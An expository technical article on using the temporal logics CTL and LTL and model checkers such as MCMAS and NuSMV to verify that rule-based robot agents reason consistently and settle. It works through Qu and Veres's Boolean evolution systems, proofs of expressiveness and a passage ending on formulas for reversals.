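# Specifying the stability and consistency of autonomous agents in the temporal logics CTL and LTL

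## Agents that follow rules, and the logics CTL and LTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL) are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. A formula in either can express a requirement such as "the brake never releases while the door is open" or "every request eventually gets an answer", and a computer program can then check whether a system meets the requirement in every possible run. Computer scientists introduced LTL in 1977 and CTL in 1981, mainly for programs whose parts run side by side. Both also suit autonomous agents, meaning robots or software that choose their own actions, especially agents that choose by explicit if-then rules. Such an agent's reasoning can go wrong even when every part works as built, because its rules may contradict each other or it may keep applying them forever without reaching a result.

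*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) opens with a contradiction based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In its shortened version of the laws, a robot may not allow a human being to come to harm, must obey human orders unless an order causes harm to humans, and must protect its own existence if this harms nobody. In the example, someone orders the robot to kill a third person and threatens suicide if it refuses. Obeying would harm the victim, and refusing would let the person who gave the order come to harm, so the first law forbids both of the robot's options. Qu and Veres suggest a meta-law under which the robot ignores communicated conditions that would make its logic contradictory. The meta-law is itself a rule, so someone still has to check whether it is consistent with the others.

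Contradictions also come from ordinary mistakes. In another example from Qu and Veres, an unmanned vehicle drives into an obstacle because it wrongly believes that every way around would do more damage. It might have corrected this belief by combining its sensor data with what it already knew about its surroundings. Two rules are enough to make an agent reason forever if it applies them until nothing changes: "if the plan is to take the lift, plan to take the stairs" and "if the plan is to take the stairs, plan to take the lift".

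### The reasoning cycle

A rule-based agent reasons in a loop, called the reasoning cycle, which it repeats at a roughly fixed rate. Qu and Veres take their version from belief-desire-intention agents, which explicitly store their beliefs, the goals they could pursue and what they have committed to.

At the start of the cycle, sensor readings become percepts, which are true-or-false statements such as "a person is standing in the doorway", and the agent adds them to its belief base. The belief base also holds "mental notes", which are beliefs that come from the agent's own internal actions. The agent then applies its rules. Some concern the physical world and can settle an uncertain percept. For example, the book on the table cannot be Tom's, because Tom's book is at his home. Others are rules of behaviour, which limit what the agent may do. The agent simulates the consequences of each available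 action over a period of time and checks the predicted events against these rules. It uses other means, such as planning, to choose one of the actions that pass, then carries out a stored plan, which consists of a trigger, a condition to test against current beliefs, and a list of actions.

Uncertain percepts add a lot of computation to the middle of the cycle. Qu and Veres hold that in a safety-critical situation a robot cannot take an action that would break its rules under some combination of truth values for the percepts it has not settled. With *k* unsettled percepts there are 2^*k* combinations, so ten unsettled percepts give 1,024 cases for each action, and the robot has to check these while it is dealing with its surroundings.

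Within one cycle, the inputs stay fixed while the values of the agent's beliefs change step by step as it applies its rules. A temporal logic can describe this internal process and the robot's outward behaviour over many cycles equally well, although "one step" means something different in each case.

### States, steps and paths

Either process must first take the form of a transition system. This consists of a set of states, the allowed steps between them, and labels that give the atomic propositions (basic statements) true in each state. One or more states are initial. For example, a small delivery robot starts in the state *wait*.

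| State | Situation | True propositions | Allowed next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wait* | the robot stands at the depot | still | *wait*, *move* |
| *move* | the robot is driving | none | *done* |
| *done* | the robot stands at the address, parcel handed over | still, delivered | *done* |

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which an allowed step leads from each state to the next. Nothing in the system forces the robot to move, so on one path from *wait* it waits forever. On every other path from *wait*, it waits for some finite number of steps, moves once, and then remains in *done*.

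Paths are infinite because many systems of interest, such as an operating system or a robot on duty, have no natural end. The 1986 definition of CTL by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore requires every state to have at least one successor. A run that stops can repeat its last state forever, which is why there is a step from *done* to *done*. Drawing all the paths from *wait* together, with their common beginnings shared, gives an infinite tree. Its trunk is made of *wait* states, and from each one a branch leads to *move* and then to *done* repeated forever. This is the computation tree that gives CTL its name.

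### LTL: true or false of a path

LTL goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The classical approach treated a program as a function from inputs to outputs, and a program was correct if it halted with the right output. That leaves out every program for which halting would be abnormal. Pnueli worked instead with a set of states, a transition relation and an initial state, a model general enough, he noted, to cover programs that manipulate physical objects, robot-driving programs among them. His logic had two temporal operators, F and G. The standard version adds X and U, and builds its formulas from an atomic proposition *p* as follows:

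φ ::= *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

"Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations in the usual way. Some authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. An LTL formula is true or false of a path. Let π be a path, and let π(*i*) be what remains of it after one drops the first *i* states, so that π(0) is π itself. Then:

- *p* holds on π if *p* labels the first state of π, and ¬ and ∧ have their ordinary meaning;
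- X φ ("next φ") holds on π if φ holds on π(1);
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds on π if φ holds on π(*i*) for some *i* ≥ 0;
- G φ ("always φ") holds on π if φ holds on π(*i*) for every *i* ≥ 0;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds on π if ψ holds on π(*i*) for some *i* ≥ 0 and φ holds on π(*j*) for every *j* < *i*.

Since *i* may be 0, the present counts as part of the future. On the path *wait*, *move*, *done*, *done*, … the formula F delivered is true, while G still and X still are both false. The formula ¬still U delivered is also false, because the robot starts out standing still with nothing delivered. It is true on the path that begins at *move*.

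Two combinations of G and F are important for agents. GF still ("always, eventually still") means that the robot stands still infinitely often: at every point in the run, it will stand still then or later. FG still ("eventually, always still") means that from some point on the robot stands still for good. A robot that shuttles forever between two stops satisfies GF still but not FG still. Reasoning that settles has the FG pattern, with "this belief keeps its value" in place of "still".

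A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its paths from initial states do. The delivery robot satisfies FG still, since it either never leaves the depot or ends up at rest in *done*. It does not satisfy F delivered, because on one path it waits forever. A system can fail both a formula and its negation. For example, the robot satisfies neither X still nor ¬X still, because X still fails if it sets off and ¬X still fails if it waits for another step.

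Qu and Veres give LTL a nonstandard semantics. They allow finite paths, and each of their temporal clauses quantifies over all paths from the current state, so □ means "on all paths, always" and ◇ means "on all paths, eventually". This makes their logic a fragment of CTL written in LTL's symbols. In the standard semantics, which LTL model checkers implement, one picks a path first and evaluates the entire formula along it.

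### CTL: true or false in a state

Clarke and Emerson (1981) introduced CTL four years after Pnueli's logic, in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*. A CTL formula is true or false in a state, and it can distinguish what must happen from what could happen. Every temporal operator in it directly follows a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here").

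φ ::= *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | AX φ | EX φ | AF φ | EF φ | AG φ | EG φ | A(φ U φ) | E(φ U φ)

Clarke and colleagues take four of these pairs as basic and define the others as abbreviations. AX φ holds in a state if φ holds in every direct successor, and EX φ if φ holds in at least one. A(φ U ψ) holds if every path from the state reaches a state where ψ holds, with φ holding in all the states before it. E(φ U ψ) requires only one such path. AF φ abbreviates A(true U φ), and EF φ abbreviates E(true U φ). AG φ abbreviates ¬EF ¬φ (no path leads to a state where φ is false), and EG φ abbreviates ¬AF ¬φ.

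| Formula | In plain words | In the state *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| AG still | whatever happens, the robot is still now and in every later state | false: it may move |
| AF delivered | delivery is inevitable | false: it may wait for ever |
| EF delivered | delivery is possible | true |
| EX still | the robot can be still in the next state | true: it can wait another step |
| EG still | the robot can stay still for ever | true |

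Quantifiers can also be nested. AG EF delivered means that delivery remains possible from every state the robot can reach, and this is true in *wait*. Delivery is still never guaranteed, and a designer would want to know both facts.

### One logic that contains both

The two ways of judging a formula are easy to confuse. In LTL, the principle that a parcel either arrives at some time or never arrives is F delivered ∨ G ¬delivered, which holds on every path of every system. Putting an A in front of each operator gives AF delivered ∨ AG ¬delivered, which is false in *wait* because delivery there is neither inevitable nor impossible. Leslie Lamport used this difference in 1980 as part of an argument that linear time is the better basis for reasoning about concurrent programs. Emerson and Halpern, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, first presented in 1983, replied that the second formula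 is a bad translation of the first. A good one is A(F delivered ∨ G ¬delivered), with a single quantifier in front of the whole formula.

CTL does not allow that formula as written, because F and G lack quantifiers of their own. Emerson and Halpern therefore defined CTL\*, in which A or E can precede any combination of temporal operators. CTL\* contains both older logics, because every CTL formula is also a CTL\* formula, and checking an LTL formula φ on a system means checking Aφ.

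CTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. Emerson and Halpern's proof that LTL cannot express EF also works for the delivery robot. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to EF delivered. The robot can deliver, so all its paths from *wait* satisfy φ. If we delete the step from *wait* to *move*, the only path left from *wait* is the one that waits for ever. That path was also in the original system, so it satisfies φ, and so does the reduced system. But delivery is impossible in the reduced system, so φ cannot be equivalent to EF delivered. The proof works because removing paths can make EF delivered false but cannot make a true LTL formula false. Emerson and Halpern also prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to the LTL formula A(FG *p*), not even the similar-looking AF AG *p*.

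They consider linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because what matters there is what holds on all paths. Branching time is necessary when a specification has to guarantee that certain alternatives exist. An agent can need both kinds of requirement. "The robot never enters the stairwell" concerns all paths, while "the robot can always still reach a safe stop" is the CTL formula AG EF stopped, which LTL cannot express.

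### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs also differ in what evidence could show a violation. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls taking the terms "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a formalism for concurrent processes, for a 1977 paper. Safety concerned what a program may do, and liveness concerned what it must eventually do. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness*.

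They take a property *P* to be a set of infinite sequences of states. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair, so that no continuation of it lies in *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lies in *P*. With α for a finite sequence, β for an infinite one and σ[*i*] for the first *i* states of σ:

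- safety: for every σ not in *P* there is an *i* such that, for every β, σ[*i*] followed by β is not in *P*;
- liveness: for every α there is a β such that α followed by β is in *P*.

`G still` is a safety property, and the sequence *wait*, *move* is enough to violate it. `F delivered` is a liveness property because even after a million steps of waiting, the robot could move and deliver. `GF still` and `FG still` are also liveness properties, since any finite run can be extended by standing still forever. The continuation may be any sequence of states, even one the system could never produce, so the classification depends only on the property.

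Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For a run to satisfy φ U ψ, φ must hold at every step before ψ first holds, which is a safety condition, and ψ must eventually hold, which is a liveness condition. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their result does not apply to a CTL formula such as EF delivered, because the formula concerns which runs exist rather than what happens in a given run.

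This distinction separates the two faults of a rule-based agent. When rules push a belief towards true and false at once, they do so at a definite step, and a log of the run up to that step is proof, so testing can expose the contradiction if it happens to reach that step. A log cannot prove that the agent will never settle, because even after ten thousand rule applications without a result, the next one might produce one. Proving that the reasoning can go on for ever requires analysing the transition system to find a loop, which is a way back to an earlier state from which the agent can repeat the same steps.

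### What a model checker does

A model checker is a program that carries out this analysis. It takes a transition system, usually as a short description in the tool's own input language, and a formula, and decides whether every run of the system satisfies the formula. If not, it can usually return a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula. For the delivery robot, it would return *wait*, *move* for G still, and *wait*, marked as repeating forever, for F delivered. A false EF formula has no counterexample of this kind, because it is false when no suitable run exists.

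Before model checking, a person had to construct the proof by hand in a deductive system, which Clarke and colleagues describe as tedious and requiring a good deal of ingenuity. Pnueli had already sketched a procedure for deciding whether one condition always leads to another in any system with finitely many states. Clarke and Emerson then described a model checking algorithm for their branching-time logic and had an experimental version running on a DEC 11/70 at Harvard. By 1986, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla could check state machines with several hundred states in seconds. Their method's running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system.

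Model checking has since become the most common formal method for robots. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues summarise a survey of papers from 2007 to 2018 that found 32 uses of model checking and three of theorem proving. The survey also found 32 cases in which researchers stated the required properties in a logic, usually a temporal one. Cardoso and colleagues suspect that model checking is popular partly because it is easy to explain to outsiders as "exhaustive testing". Their example is a planetary rover in which a reasoning agent chooses among the plans that a planner offers. The requirement on the agent has the "eventually" form. If every plan on offer contains the goal location, the agent must eventually select a plan no longer than any of the others.

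Model checking is exhaustive only for the transition system that the tool receives, and engineers often have to leave out detail to keep the check within the available time and memory. For an agent that reasons by rules, the transition system has to come from the rule base. Qu and Veres derive it from what they call a Boolean evolution system, a set of Boolean variables that guarded rules update repeatedly.

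## Turning a rule base into a transition system

A Boolean evolution system consists of a finite set of variables and a finite set of rules. The variables represent the agent's beliefs, available actions and predicted events within one reasoning cycle. Qu and Veres call a variable known if it is true or false at the start of the cycle, and unknown if it starts with the value "unknown". Firm percepts and possible actions become known variables, while uncertain percepts and predicted events become unknown ones. These names describe only the start of the cycle, because a rule can later make an unknown variable true or false, or overwrite a known one.

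A valuation assigns a value to every variable. If the variables are *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, the string 1?0 stands for the valuation in which *a* is true, *b* is unknown and *c* is false.

Each rule has the form *g* → *X*. The guard *g* is a formula built from the variables with "and", "or" and "not", and *X* sets one variable to true or false. For example, *g* → *b* means "if *g* is true, make *b* true", and *g* → ¬*b* means "if *g* is true, make *b* false". Two rules with the same guard can share a line, as in *g* → ¬*b* ∧ *c*. A rule is enabled when its guard is true. No rule can set a variable to unknown, so once a variable has a value, it always has one.

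The arrow in a rule is an instruction that works in one direction only, unlike logical implication. A logician who knows that *a* implies *b* and that *b* is false concludes that *a* is false. An agent with the rule *a* → *b* does not draw this conclusion. The rule is not enabled while *a* is unknown, so *a* stays unknown.

A guard that mentions unknown variables may itself be unknown. Qu and Veres do not give truth tables for this case, but *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬* (Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard set for logic programs. It ranks false below unknown and unknown below true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and the negation of unknown is unknown. The guard *person* ∨ ¬*person* is therefore unknown whenever *person* is, so its rule does not fire, even though the guard would be true whether *person* turned out to be true or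 false.

### One step of reasoning

Under synchronous semantics, the agent applies all enabled rules at once. It evaluates every guard on the old valuation and then gives each variable *b* its new value:

- true, if some enabled rule makes *b* true;
- false, if some enabled rule makes *b* false;
- the old value, if no enabled rule sets *b*.

The first two cases can both apply, and then the definition gives *b* two values at once. The transition system has to handle this.

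Qu and Veres also assume that every valuation enables at least one rule. Their own examples break this assumption, but it is unnecessary. If no rule is enabled, every variable keeps its value, so the valuation repeats and the path continues for ever, as CTL requires.

Under interleaving semantics, the agent applies only one enabled rule in each step, and the variables that the rule does not set keep their values. The choice among the enabled rules is arbitrary, so the transition system has a step for each of them.

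A real rule engine may follow neither scheme exactly. *Testing, Verification and Improvements of Timeliness in ROS processes* (Hazim, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes LISA, a framework for robot agents that goes through its rules in a fixed rotation until no new beliefs appear. Interleaving semantics allows every such run, so a property that holds on every interleaving path also holds for LISA. However, the interleaving model may also contain faulty runs that LISA's fixed order never produces. A result from the synchronous model may not carry over to LISA, whether the property holds or fails.

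### States, starting points and successors

The states of the transition system are the valuations. With *m* unknown and *n* known variables, there are 3^*m* × 2^*n* states. In an initial state, every unknown variable has the value *unknown* and the known variables have any combination of values, so there are 2^*n* initial states. With ten variables of each kind, there are 60,466,176 states, of which 1,024 are initial.

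In the synchronous model, a valuation has exactly one successor unless rules assign opposite values to the same variable. If this happens to *k* variables, each can become either true or false, so the valuation has 2^*k* successors. Branching in this model therefore always results from a contradiction between rules.

The labels record the value of each variable. A known variable needs two atomic propositions, "*b* is true" and "*b* is false", and an unknown variable needs a third for "*b* is unknown". A single proposition would not do, because its negation could not distinguish false from unknown. (Qu and Veres's definition attaches the "unknown" label to states where the variable is true, which is evidently a slip.)

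The choice of initial states affects safety. Suppose a robot has the rules *order* → *go* and *person* → ¬*go*, where *order* is true and *person*, an uncertain percept, is unknown. The first rule makes *go* true, the second never fires, and the model contains no contradiction. But if someone is standing in the doorway, the rules assign opposite values to *go*. Qu and Veres write that the initial states capture all possible input values of the unknown variables, but each of those states contains only the value "unknown" for these variables. The model thus shows what the agent concludes while the percept is unknown, not what would follow if it were true. To cover both outcomes, a designer can declare the percept as a known variable. Each percept declared this way doubles the number of initial states.

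### A rule base with three variables

Qu and Veres's smallest example has the rules *a* → ¬*b* ∧ *c* and ¬*b* → ¬*c*. The first line combines two rules, so there are three in all. The variable *a* is known, and *b* and *c* are unknown. That gives 3² × 2 = 18 states, two of them initial. Under synchronous semantics the rules lead to only four:

| Valuation (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Enabled rules | Orders | Next valuation |
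|---|---|---|---|
| 0?? | none | none | 0?? |
| 1?? | *a* → ¬*b*, *a* → *c* | *b* false, *c* true | 101 |
| 101 | all three | *b* false, *c* true, *c* false | 101 or 100 |
| 100 | all three | *b* false, *c* true, *c* false | 101 or 100 |

If *a* is false, the guard ¬*b* is unknown, no rule fires, and the valuation repeats forever. If *a* is true, the first step produces no contradiction, because *b* is still unknown and the last rule does not fire. In the second step *b* is false, so that rule requires *c* to be false while *a* → *c* still requires it to be true. A check of the initial valuations alone would miss this contradiction.

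One path from 1?? goes to 101 and stays there. A log of the values along this path would look as if the reasoning had settled normally. The fault shows up in the other arrow out of 101, or in the two rules with opposite orders that are enabled there.

### Writing it for a model checker

MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents developed at Imperial College London, takes its models in a language called ISPL. Qu and Veres encode the whole rule base as one ISPL agent with a single action that is always available. Each known variable becomes a Boolean variable, and each unknown one has the possible values True, False and Unknown. The initial condition sets *b* and *c* to Unknown and does not mention *a*, so both values of *a* are possible at the start. Each rule then becomes one line, with the assignment first and the guard after it:

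```
b=False if a=true;
c=True  if a=true;
c=False if b=False;
```

Qu and Veres print the last line the wrong way round, as `b=False if c=False`, and their accepted journal manuscript has the same error. With the reversed line, *c* becomes true in the first step and nothing ever makes it false, so the line never fires. The valuation 101 then has itself as its only successor, 100 is unreachable, and the contradiction the example was meant to demonstrate disappears. A model checker given this program would correctly find no conflict. This small mistake survived in two versions of the paper, which is a good reason to generate such code from the rules automatically, as Qu and Veres propose.

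The update scheme is a second possible source of error. According to Imperial College London's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, the default setting, MultiAssignment, uses interleaving semantics: it executes one line at a time and leaves all other variables of that agent unchanged. The alternative, SingleAssignment, updates different variables simultaneously and requires a line at the top of the program. In the manual's test model, the same formula is true under MultiAssignment and false under SingleAssignment. Qu and Veres's printed fragments do not include a line that selects a setting. Without such a line, the default applies, and a fork in the model may only reflect a free choice between two compatible rules.

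MCMAS reports the number of reachable states, which provides a quick test for both mistakes. The correct program has four reachable states under SingleAssignment and six under MultiAssignment, which adds the half-finished valuations 10? and 1?1. With the reversed line, the counts drop to three and five.

Qu and Veres consider the input language of another model checker, NuSMV, similar enough for the same translation. That is true of ordinary updates, but the two tools treat opposite orders differently. A NuSMV program defines the next value of each variable, usually with a list of cases. The manual from FBK, the research institute in Trento behind the tool, specifies that the first case with a true condition determines the result. If a programmer lists *a* → *c* first and ¬*b* → ¬*c* second, the first rule silently wins and the contradiction disappears again. A faithful version has to give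 the conflict a case of its own, ahead of the others:

```
next(c) := case
  a & b = no : {yes, no};
  a          : yes;
  b = no     : no;
  TRUE       : c;
esac;
```

The set `{yes, no}` allows either value and so produces the two successors.

Other ways of writing the rules fail more visibly. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial* that NuSMV rejects a program that assigns the same variable twice. A programmer can instead state the rules as direct constraints on the next state, but then 101 has no successor, since no value of *c* satisfies both constraints. The tutorial warns that states without successors can make specifications vacuously true. NuSMV also treats a variable without any assignment as a free input that may change at every step, whereas a Boolean evolution system keeps its value unchanged. The program therefore needs the line `next(a) := a`.

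NuSMV used to support interleaving semantics through processes that take turns, but its developers have deprecated them since version 2.5.0. A modeller can instead add an unconstrained variable whose value determines which rule applies in each step.

### What the translation leaves out

The model does not represent quantities, so "the battery is below 20 per cent" and "the battery is below 10 per cent" become two unconnected variables. Because the initial states include every combination of known values, some describe a battery that is below 10 per cent but not below 20. A contradiction found from such a state is a false alarm. The designer can exclude these states in the initial condition, but has to think of every such connection between variables.

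The model also does not measure elapsed time. A step is one round of rule application, however long it takes, and the events the robot predicts enter the rule base without their dates or durations. A proof that the reasoning ends within five steps would therefore not show whether it ends before the robot reaches the wall.

Qu and Veres treat a percept with a probability below 1 as uncertain and represent it as unknown unless other rules determine whether it is true. This discards degrees of belief, so an object that the camera detects with 99 per cent confidence has the same effect on the reasoning as one it detects with 51 per cent confidence.

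The last loss is the ability to make statements about objects in general. Qu and Veres allow predicates with arguments, such as *roll*(*O*) for "object *O* rolls across the table", but only where the result is equivalent to propositional logic, which has no variables for objects. Each predicate and rule therefore needs a separate copy for every object. A relation between two objects, such as "*x* stands on *y*", needs 25 propositional variables for five objects. If all 25 are unknown, they alone have 3^25 valuations, about 847 billion. The model covers only the listed objects, so a check with five cups on the table does not extend to a sixth.

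### Boolean networks and 4QL

Since the 1960s, biologists have used Boolean networks, a close relative of this model, to describe how genes switch one another on and off. A Boolean network has *N* variables, each true or false, and therefore 2^*N* states. Each variable has an update function that computes its next value from the current state. In the synchronous version, every state has exactly one successor, so every run eventually becomes periodic, as *Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* (2025) notes. In the generalized asynchronous version, described in *A Boolean encoding of the Most Permissive semantics for Boolean networks* (2026), any subset of the variables may update together.

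Besides lacking an unknown value, a Boolean network cannot represent rules that assign opposite values to a variable at the same time, because each variable's function returns only one value. Converting the three-variable rule base into a network therefore requires deciding in advance whether *a* → *c* or ¬*b* → ¬*c* prevails, which removes the conflict. When none of a variable's rules applies, the variable keeps its last value in a Boolean evolution system but becomes false in the networks that Trinh and colleagues derive from Datalog, a rule language for databases.

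The query language 4QL keeps the contradiction and marks it as inconsistent. *Logical Foundations and Complexity of 4QL, a Query Language with Unrestricted Negation* (Małuszyński and Szałas, 2010) uses four truth values: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. As in a Boolean evolution system, rules may conclude that something is false, and an unknown premise leads to no conclusion. The paper's algorithm first derives everything it can while treating *c* and ¬*c* as unrelated statements, then marks as inconsistent whatever it has derived in both forms, and finally passes the mark on to conclusions that depend on it. For the three-variable rule base with *a* given as a fact, the result is *a* true, *b* false and *c* inconsistent. Every set of rules has exactly one such result, which can be computed in time polynomial in the amount of data.

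4QL does not distinguish earlier from later, however. Given the fact *a* and the rule *a* → ¬*a*, it classifies *a* as inconsistent. A Boolean evolution system that starts with *a* true makes it false in one step and then stops. The system is never required to make *a* both true and false in the same step. Derivations in basic 4QL only add conclusions, so they always end, and the language cannot represent an agent that never stops changing its mind. Qu and Veres also point out that the 4QL algorithm could check consistency, but only for one starting valuation at a time, whereas a model checker examines all 2^*n* valuations in a single run.

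## Consistency: rules that never pull a belief two ways

A Boolean evolution system runs step by step, so a definition of consistency has to name the events that must not happen along the way. Qu and Veres name three:

1. Two enabled rules give the same variable opposite values in the same step.
2. A rule gives a known variable the opposite of its initial value.
3. A rule reverses an unknown variable after it has become true or false.

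The first event is a clash, and the other two are reversals. A rule base is consistent in the strict sense if no run from any initial state contains a clash or a reversal. This definition covers consistency during reasoning, not whether an agent can meet several requirements at once.

The rules *order* → *go* and *person* → ¬*go* clash when *order* and *person* are both true. The single rule *a* → ¬*a* clashes with no other rule, but it makes *a* false when *a* is true.

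### Reversals and fixed inputs

A reversal is a fault only while the agent's inputs stay fixed. If a robot believes that a door is closed and its camera shows the door open in the next cycle, the belief changes because the door has moved. Within one reasoning cycle, the agent takes in no new readings, so only a rule can change the belief, and that rule then contradicts the percept from which the reasoning started. Qu and Veres count reversals as inconsistencies for this reason.

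An agent that receives messages while it reasons needs a finer distinction, between static facts, whose truth value cannot change during the reasoning, and dynamic facts, whose truth value can. In *Formal Consistency Verification of Deliberative Agents with respect to Communication Protocols*, Ramirez and de Antonio have the designer mark each fact as one or the other, and they let new information from sensors or other agents replace older information that contradicts it. They also accept rules that delete their own premise, such as *p* → ¬*p*. In classical logic such a rule contradicts the fact *p*, but they read it as a statement about successive moments, with *p* true at one and false at the next.

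Even with fixed inputs, a ban on all reversals can be too strict, because an agent's first perceptions may be wrong. In one of Qu and Veres's examples, a household robot sees what looks like an object rolling across a table, but it may be only a light effect. One rule makes "the object is rolling" false if a better sensor does not detect it. Under the strict definition, this useful correction would count as an inconsistency. Qu and Veres therefore call reversals "solvable" if the reasoning still ends in a settled valuation, one that no enabled rule changes, but they continue to forbid clashes.

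Their example of a rule base that passes the relaxed test has one known variable, *a*, and three unknown ones. Sorted by the variable they set, its rules are:

| Variable | Guards of rules that make it true | Guards of rules that make it false |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | none | *b* ∧ *d* |
| *b* | *a*; *c* ∧ *d* | ¬*c* ∧ *d* |
| *c* | ¬*b* ∧ *d* | *b* ∧ *d* |
| *d* | *a* | *b* ∧ *c* |

If *a* starts out true, the synchronous run is 1???, 11?1, 0101, 0001, 0011, 0111, 0100, where it stops. No step contains a clash, but the rules reverse *a* and *d* once each and *b* and *c* twice each. The argument from faulty perception accounts for only some of these reversals. If *a* was a mistake, the agent should give up *a* and whatever it inferred from *a* alone, but that does not explain why *b* should go from true to false and back to true.

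### A clash as a fork in the transition system

Let *b*=1 stand for the proposition "*b* is true" and *b*=0 for "*b* is false". In the synchronous model, the successors of a state differ only in the variables over which rules clash, so the formula EX *b*=1 ∧ EX *b*=0 is true in exactly those states where rules clash over *b*. To forbid such states everywhere, Qu and Veres negate the formula for each variable and put AG in front:

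AG (¬(EX *b*₁=1 ∧ EX *b*₁=0) ∧ … ∧ ¬(EX *b*ₙ=1 ∧ EX *b*ₙ=0))

For a single variable, the common shorthand is AG ¬(EX *b* ∧ EX ¬*b*).

### Why LTL cannot express the fork

On each path out of a clash, *b* takes only one of the two values in the next state. Deleting the path quantifiers from the CTL formula gives the LTL formula G ¬(X *b*=1 ∧ X *b*=0), which is useless because *b* is never both true and false in one state, so the formula is true on every path of every system.

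Two small systems show that no LTL formula can express consistency. The variable *b* is true in the state *yes*, false in the state *no*, and unknown in all the others. Once a system reaches *yes* or *no*, it stays there forever.

| System | Steps | Sequences of values of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| late choice | *start* to *middle*; *middle* to *yes* or *no* | ?, ?, 1, 1, … and ?, ?, 0, 0, … |
| early choice | *start* to *left* or *right*; *left* to *yes*; *right* to *no* | ?, ?, 1, 1, … and ?, ?, 0, 0, … |

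In the late-choice system, *middle* has successors with both values of *b*, so AG ¬(EX *b*=1 ∧ EX *b*=0) is false. In the early-choice system, no state has successors with both values, so the formula is true. Kfoury (2018) notes in *Model-Checking* that an LTL formula that is true in one system is also true in every system whose label sequences all occur in the first. These two systems have the same label sequences, so every LTL formula has the same truth value in both, and none is equivalent to the CTL formula.

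This proof has a gap for rule bases. The states *left* and *right* carry the same label, and in a model whose labels record every variable, they would be the same valuation. An LTL formula might therefore still work for rule bases, even though none works for transition systems in general. Three rule bases with a known variable *p* and an unknown variable *b* show that no such formula exists.

| Rules | Runs that start with *p* true | Clash |
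|---|---|---|
| *p* → *b*, *p* → ¬*p* | 1?, 01, 01, … | no |
| *p* → ¬*b*, *p* → ¬*p* | 1?, 00, 00, … | no |
| *p* → *b*, *p* → ¬*b*, *p* → ¬*p* | both of the above | yes |

If *p* starts out false, all three stay at 0? forever. Suppose some LTL formula about the values of *p* and *b* were true of exactly the rule bases without a clash. It would hold on every path of the first two rule bases. Every path of the third is also a path of one of the first two, so the formula would hold for the third too, even though the third has a clash.

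Qu and Veres reach the same conclusion without a proof, arguing that LTL can only specify linear properties. They are right about standard LTL, but in their nonstandard version ¬○¬ means "in some next state", which is EX, so that logic can express the fork.

Kfoury cites a theorem that any CTL formula is either equivalent to the LTL formula left after deleting its path quantifiers, or equivalent to no LTL formula. A program can therefore decide whether a given CTL requirement has an LTL version. According to Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL*, Clarke and Draghicescu proved this in 1988, but the opposite question, whether a given LTL formula has a CTL version, remained open. Benerecetti and colleagues show that this question becomes decidable if CTL also has operators that refer to the past.

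### Overlapping guards

The fork disappears from the problem if the labels also record which rules are enabled. Two rules *g* → *b* and *h* → ¬*b* clash in a state exactly when both guards are true there. Qu and Veres go through every pair of rules that give one variable opposite values. If the two guards can be true together, they add a new proposition *C*, which labels all the states where *g* ∧ *h* is true. With *C*₁ to *C*ₘ for all such pairs, a rule base is free of clashes if it satisfies either of these formulas:

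- CTL: ¬EF (*C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₘ)
- LTL: G ¬(*C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₘ)

Both mean that no reachable state contains a clash. Checking consistency therefore reduces to checking reachability, which means finding out whether any run from an initial state arrives at a state of a certain kind. A model checker can test each state for *C* as it finds it and stop at the first clash. G ¬*C* is also a safety property, so its counterexample is a finite run that ends in a clash. A counterexample to the fork formula consists of a run and two different next steps.

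The LTL version does not conflict with the proof above, because it includes the guards, which differ between rule bases. In the third rule base of the proof, *C* is true wherever *p* is true. The first two have no opposing rules and therefore no *C*. No single formula about *p* and *b* covers all three, but a program can generate the right formula for each rule base from its rules.

Overlapping guards cause no inconsistency if no run reaches the overlap. The rule base with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* has four pairs of opposing rules. In two pairs the guards exclude each other, and in the other two they overlap where *a* ∧ ¬*c* ∧ *d* or *a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c* is true. Under synchronous semantics, *a* is true only in the first two valuations of the run, and *c* is still unknown in both, so the run never enters either overlap, although a check of the rules' text alone would have wrongly flagged both pairs.

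Ramirez and de Antonio work backwards from a contradiction the designer wants to exclude, tracing it through the rules to the starting facts and the order of messages that would produce it. They prefer this because running a model of the agent on every valid input often takes a great deal of computation.

Qu and Veres write the LTL formula as ¬◇(*C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₘ), which is equivalent to the version with G in standard LTL. But under their nonstandard reading of ◇, the formula requires only that some path avoids every clash. This makes no difference over infinite paths in the synchronous model, because all runs from one initial state are identical up to the first clash. Under interleaving semantics, a rule base that clashes on some paths but not others would satisfy the formula.

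### Formulas for reversals

A reversal takes place between a state and its successor. Both lie on a single path, so each logic can express its absence:

- CTL: AG (¬(*b*=1 ∧ EX *b*=0) ∧ ¬(*b*=0 ∧ EX *b*=1))
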